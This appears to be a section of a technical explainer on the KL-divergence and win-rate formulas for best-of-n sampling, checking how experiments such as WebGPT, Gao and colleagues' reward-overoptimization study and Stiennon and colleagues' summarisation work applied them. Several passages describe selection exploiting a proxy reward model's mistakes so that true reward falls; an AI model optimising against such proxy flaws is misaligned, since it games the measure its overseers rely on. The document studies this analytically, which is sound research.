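In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to browse the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum. For their main evaluations they picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on the size of the model. OpenAI's 2022 post used the largest WebGPT model to illustrate the KL formula. According to the post, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence. Because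 the formula is an upper bound, 60,000 is a minimum. If the highest-scoring answer has a probability above 0.000045, best-of-n can't reach 10 nats at any n.

Gao and colleagues gave the formula its most prominent role. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. They then selected answers with a proxy and measured the gold reward. For best-of-n, they fitted

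gold reward = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

where the KL comes from the formula. The curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, as selection increasingly exploits the proxy's mistakes. They chose this form using data up to n = 1000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

The successful test shows that the gold reward is predictable from n. It doesn't test the KL formula, because d was computed from n alone. Gao and colleagues also found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for two sizes of policy. For best-of-n, this means only that it peaked at almost the same n. The true divergences could differ if one policy repeats responses more often than the other.

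| Experiment | Largest n | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nakano and colleagues | 64 | 3.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, choosing the curve | 1000 | 5.9 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2048 | 6.6 |
| Gao and colleagues, testing the curve | 60,000 | 10.0 |

Beirami and colleagues list six works from 2020 to 2024 that state the formula as an equality. Recent theoretical papers are more careful. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, both from 2025, call it an upper bound. In 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar set a KL budget equal to the formula only after assuming that rewards never tie, and for a finite vocabulary they treat the same value as a limit. These examples don't show whether experimenters have also changed their chart labels.

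### Which way the points move

Most of these charts plot a measured reward or win rate against a KL value from the formula. Each point is at the correct height but may be too far to the right. Beirami and colleagues call such curves "conservative" because best-of-n achieves the plotted result with no more divergence than the chart shows.

This reassurance disappears if the win rate also comes from its formula. The earlier pass/fail example, with a pass probability of 0.1 and n = 16, shows the difference:

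| Source of the values | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both exact | 1.416 | 0.857 |
| Exact win rate, KL from its formula | 1.835 | 0.857 |
| Both from the formulas | 1.835 | 0.941 |

The second row makes best-of-n look worse than it is. The third row lies on the curve for scores that never tie, which gives a win rate of 0.910 at 1.416 nats. A chart drawn entirely from formulas would therefore overstate the win rate at that divergence by about five percentage points. The small counterexamples to Beirami and colleagues' conjecture show that such a chart can also understate the win rate, but by less than one percentage point.

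A chart that uses the formula may not be conservative where the measured reward falls, as it eventually does in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Moving the curve to the left raises the reward at a given KL before the peak but lowers it afterwards, so the true gold reward beyond the peak may be lower than the chart shows. The chart still gives a valid guarantee of the reward attainable within a KL budget, because anyone with that budget could choose a smaller n and get the higher reward.

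### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

There is no comparable formula for the KL divergence of a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under that policy and under the original model. With exact token probabilities, this estimate is correct on average, though it can be too high or too low for a finite sample. A chart of both methods therefore compares an estimate for reinforcement learning with an upper bound for best-of-n.

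This strengthens the usual conclusion that best-of-n gains more per nat of KL divergence. In WebGPT, the largest model trained with reinforcement learning had a divergence of about 12 nats from its starting model, summed over a whole browsing session. People preferred its answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. They preferred best-of-64 answers 68% of the time, at a divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the distribution that supplied the samples. Best-of-n would need at least 440,000 samples to reach 12 nats.

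Part of this advantage may be unrelated to KL divergence. Nakano and colleagues point out that with best-of-64, the model can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. They also trained the reward model mostly on answers from the starting model and from best-of-n, which may have made the reward model harder for best-of-n to exploit.

Sampling temperature can undermine the guarantee because the formula measures divergence from the distribution that supplied the draws. For Stiennon and colleagues, that was the model at temperature 0.7. Suppose a model writes 40 tokens, choosing each from two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 produces a KL divergence of 0.87 nats from the original distribution before any selection. If the reinforcement-learning divergence is measured from the original model at temperature 1, the formula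 omits this shift and may understate the comparable divergence for best-of-n. The same caution applies to WebGPT, whose main evaluations used a temperature of 0.8.

Gao and colleagues also plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, a comparison that uses no KL values and so can't be affected by an error in the KL formula. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike on this plot. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in the proxy reward to match best-of-n, but it reached a higher peak in the gold reward.

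### How large the error is for long answers

A learned reward model produces real-valued scores, but computers round them, so different answers can still tie. For fine rounding, the earlier second-order estimate leads to

KL gap ≈ h²Δ²/12,

where Δ is the rounding step and h is the rate at which the share of still better answers shrinks as the score rises, measured near the top 1/n. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, h is about 3.4 at n = 1000 and 4.4 at n = 60,000. Rounding every score to the nearest tenth would then make the formula only about 0.01 nats too high at n = 1000 and 0.02 at n = 60,000. Rounding in a typical reward model is finer than this and can be ignored.

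Repeated texts matter more. The error is negligible when n is below a tenth of the effective number of answers. With the branching factors given earlier for story writing and for reasoning, 2.17 and 1.28, the necessary lengths are approximately:

| n | Tokens needed at 2.17 | Tokens needed at 1.28 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 8 | 26 |
| 2048 | 13 | 40 |
| 60,000 | 17 | 54 |

WebGPT's paragraph-length answers are easily long enough for the formula to be accurate. The summaries are less certain, because Stiennon and colleagues used posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. At a branching factor of 2.17, the formula is accurate even for 24-token summaries. At 1.28, a 24-token summary would have about 370 equally likely alternatives, and the formula would be 0.73 nats too high at n = 2048. Neither branching factor comes from a summarisation model, so these are only rough limits.

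Gao and colleagues used prompts that cover a broad range of instructions, including some with naturally short answers. One is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. In a published sample of winners, best-of-10 returned "A sponge". The listed winners for n = 30 and above were all full sentences, and most were worse answers.

The formula remains nearly accurate in such a case. If "A sponge" has a probability of 5% and occupies the ranks from 0.85 to 0.90, it adds at most about 0.004 nats to the error at any n, because as n grows, best-of-n soon selects higher-ranked responses almost every time. If the proxy had ranked it highest, the formula would be about 2.9 nats too high at n = 1000.

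If, in a plausible mix of prompts, the top answer had a probability of 0.3 on one prompt in ten and the formula were exact on the rest, the average divergence would be below the formula by 0.47 nats at n = 1000 and 0.88 nats at n = 60,000. Because Gao and colleagues plot the square root of the KL, the points would move left by only 4% to 5%. This would change the fitted coefficients somewhat, but it wouldn't explain the large difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

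### Selecting block by block

Applying the formula takes more care when selection happens several times within one answer. In blockwise best-of-n, which Beirami and colleagues attribute to Mudgal and colleagues (2024), the reward function must score unfinished answers, ideally by predicting the reward of the finished answer.

The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences of its blocks, each measured given the text before it. The total is therefore at most the average number of blocks times the KL formula, which is the limit given earlier. This average is over answers from the new policy. If selection favours longer answers, averaging over ordinary answers instead would make the limit too low.

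For a 200-token answer and n = 8, the limit depends heavily on the length of the blocks:

| Tokens per block | Blocks | Limit on the KL (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 7 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 25 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 200 | 240.9 |

Choosing among complete answers would require an n of about 12,500 to reach a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Blockwise selection with 32-token blocks can reach the same divergence while generating as many tokens as eight full answers. Beirami and colleagues write that the blockwise method generally achieves similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller.

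The limit would be exact if blocks never tied, but short blocks tie frequently because a model often has only one or two plausible next tokens. When the highest-scoring token has a probability of 0.99, choosing it adds at most 0.01 nats, while the limit is 1.2 nats. At a branching factor of 1.28, a 200-token answer has about e^49 effective alternatives. If they were equally likely, no policy's divergence from the model could exceed 49.4 nats, so the limit for one-token blocks would be at least 4.8 times the true divergence. A 32-token block has about 2,700 effective alternatives, and the limit for blocks of that length would be nearly exact.

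The earlier estimator d_n gives a tighter bound. We can compute it from the probability of each selected block and add up the results over the answer. If different blocks get different scores, the average of d_n is an upper bound on the divergence for each block, so the average of the sum is an upper bound on the total divergence.

### When someone else judges the answers

The win-rate formula assumes that the scorer used to select answers also decides which answer wins. For n = 64, it gives a win rate of 98.5%. Nakano and colleagues found that, 68% of the time, people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to the same model's answers without selection.

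The 68% figure is easy to confuse with two others from the same study. People preferred best-of-64 answers to human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The win-rate formula doesn't apply to either figure, because the competing answers did not come from the reference policy.

When the judge differs from the selecting reward, n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate. If the judge's scores are unrelated to that reward, the win rate is 50%. If the judge ranks answers in exactly the opposite order and there are no ties, it falls to 1/(n+1), or 1.5% at n = 64. A selector that ranked answers exactly as the judge does would reach 68% with an n of only about 2.1. By this measure, the reward model's choice among 64 answers was only slightly better, in people's judgment, than a perfect choice between two.

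Disagreement among people probably explains only part of the shortfall. WebGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each pair has a correct verdict and every labeler independently gets it wrong with the same probability, 73% agreement implies an error rate of 16%, which would lower a win rate of 98.5% to about 83%. The rest of the drop, from 83% to 68%, would come from differences between the reward model's ranking and the one people were trying to apply. This split is rough because labelers may disagree more about two answers from the same model and less about answers of very different quality.

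The same problem appears in summarisation, where Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries with learned reward models and with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. For a given n, both formulas give the same values for either scorer, but human preference peaked at a smaller n and a substantially lower level with ROUGE. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50% when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

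Nakano and colleagues predicted human preference without collecting new labels for every n by scoring the selected answers with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. Its predictions closely matched human preference up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected it to overestimate human preference at larger n, because strong enough selection would eventually favor answers that both reward models mistakenly score too highly.
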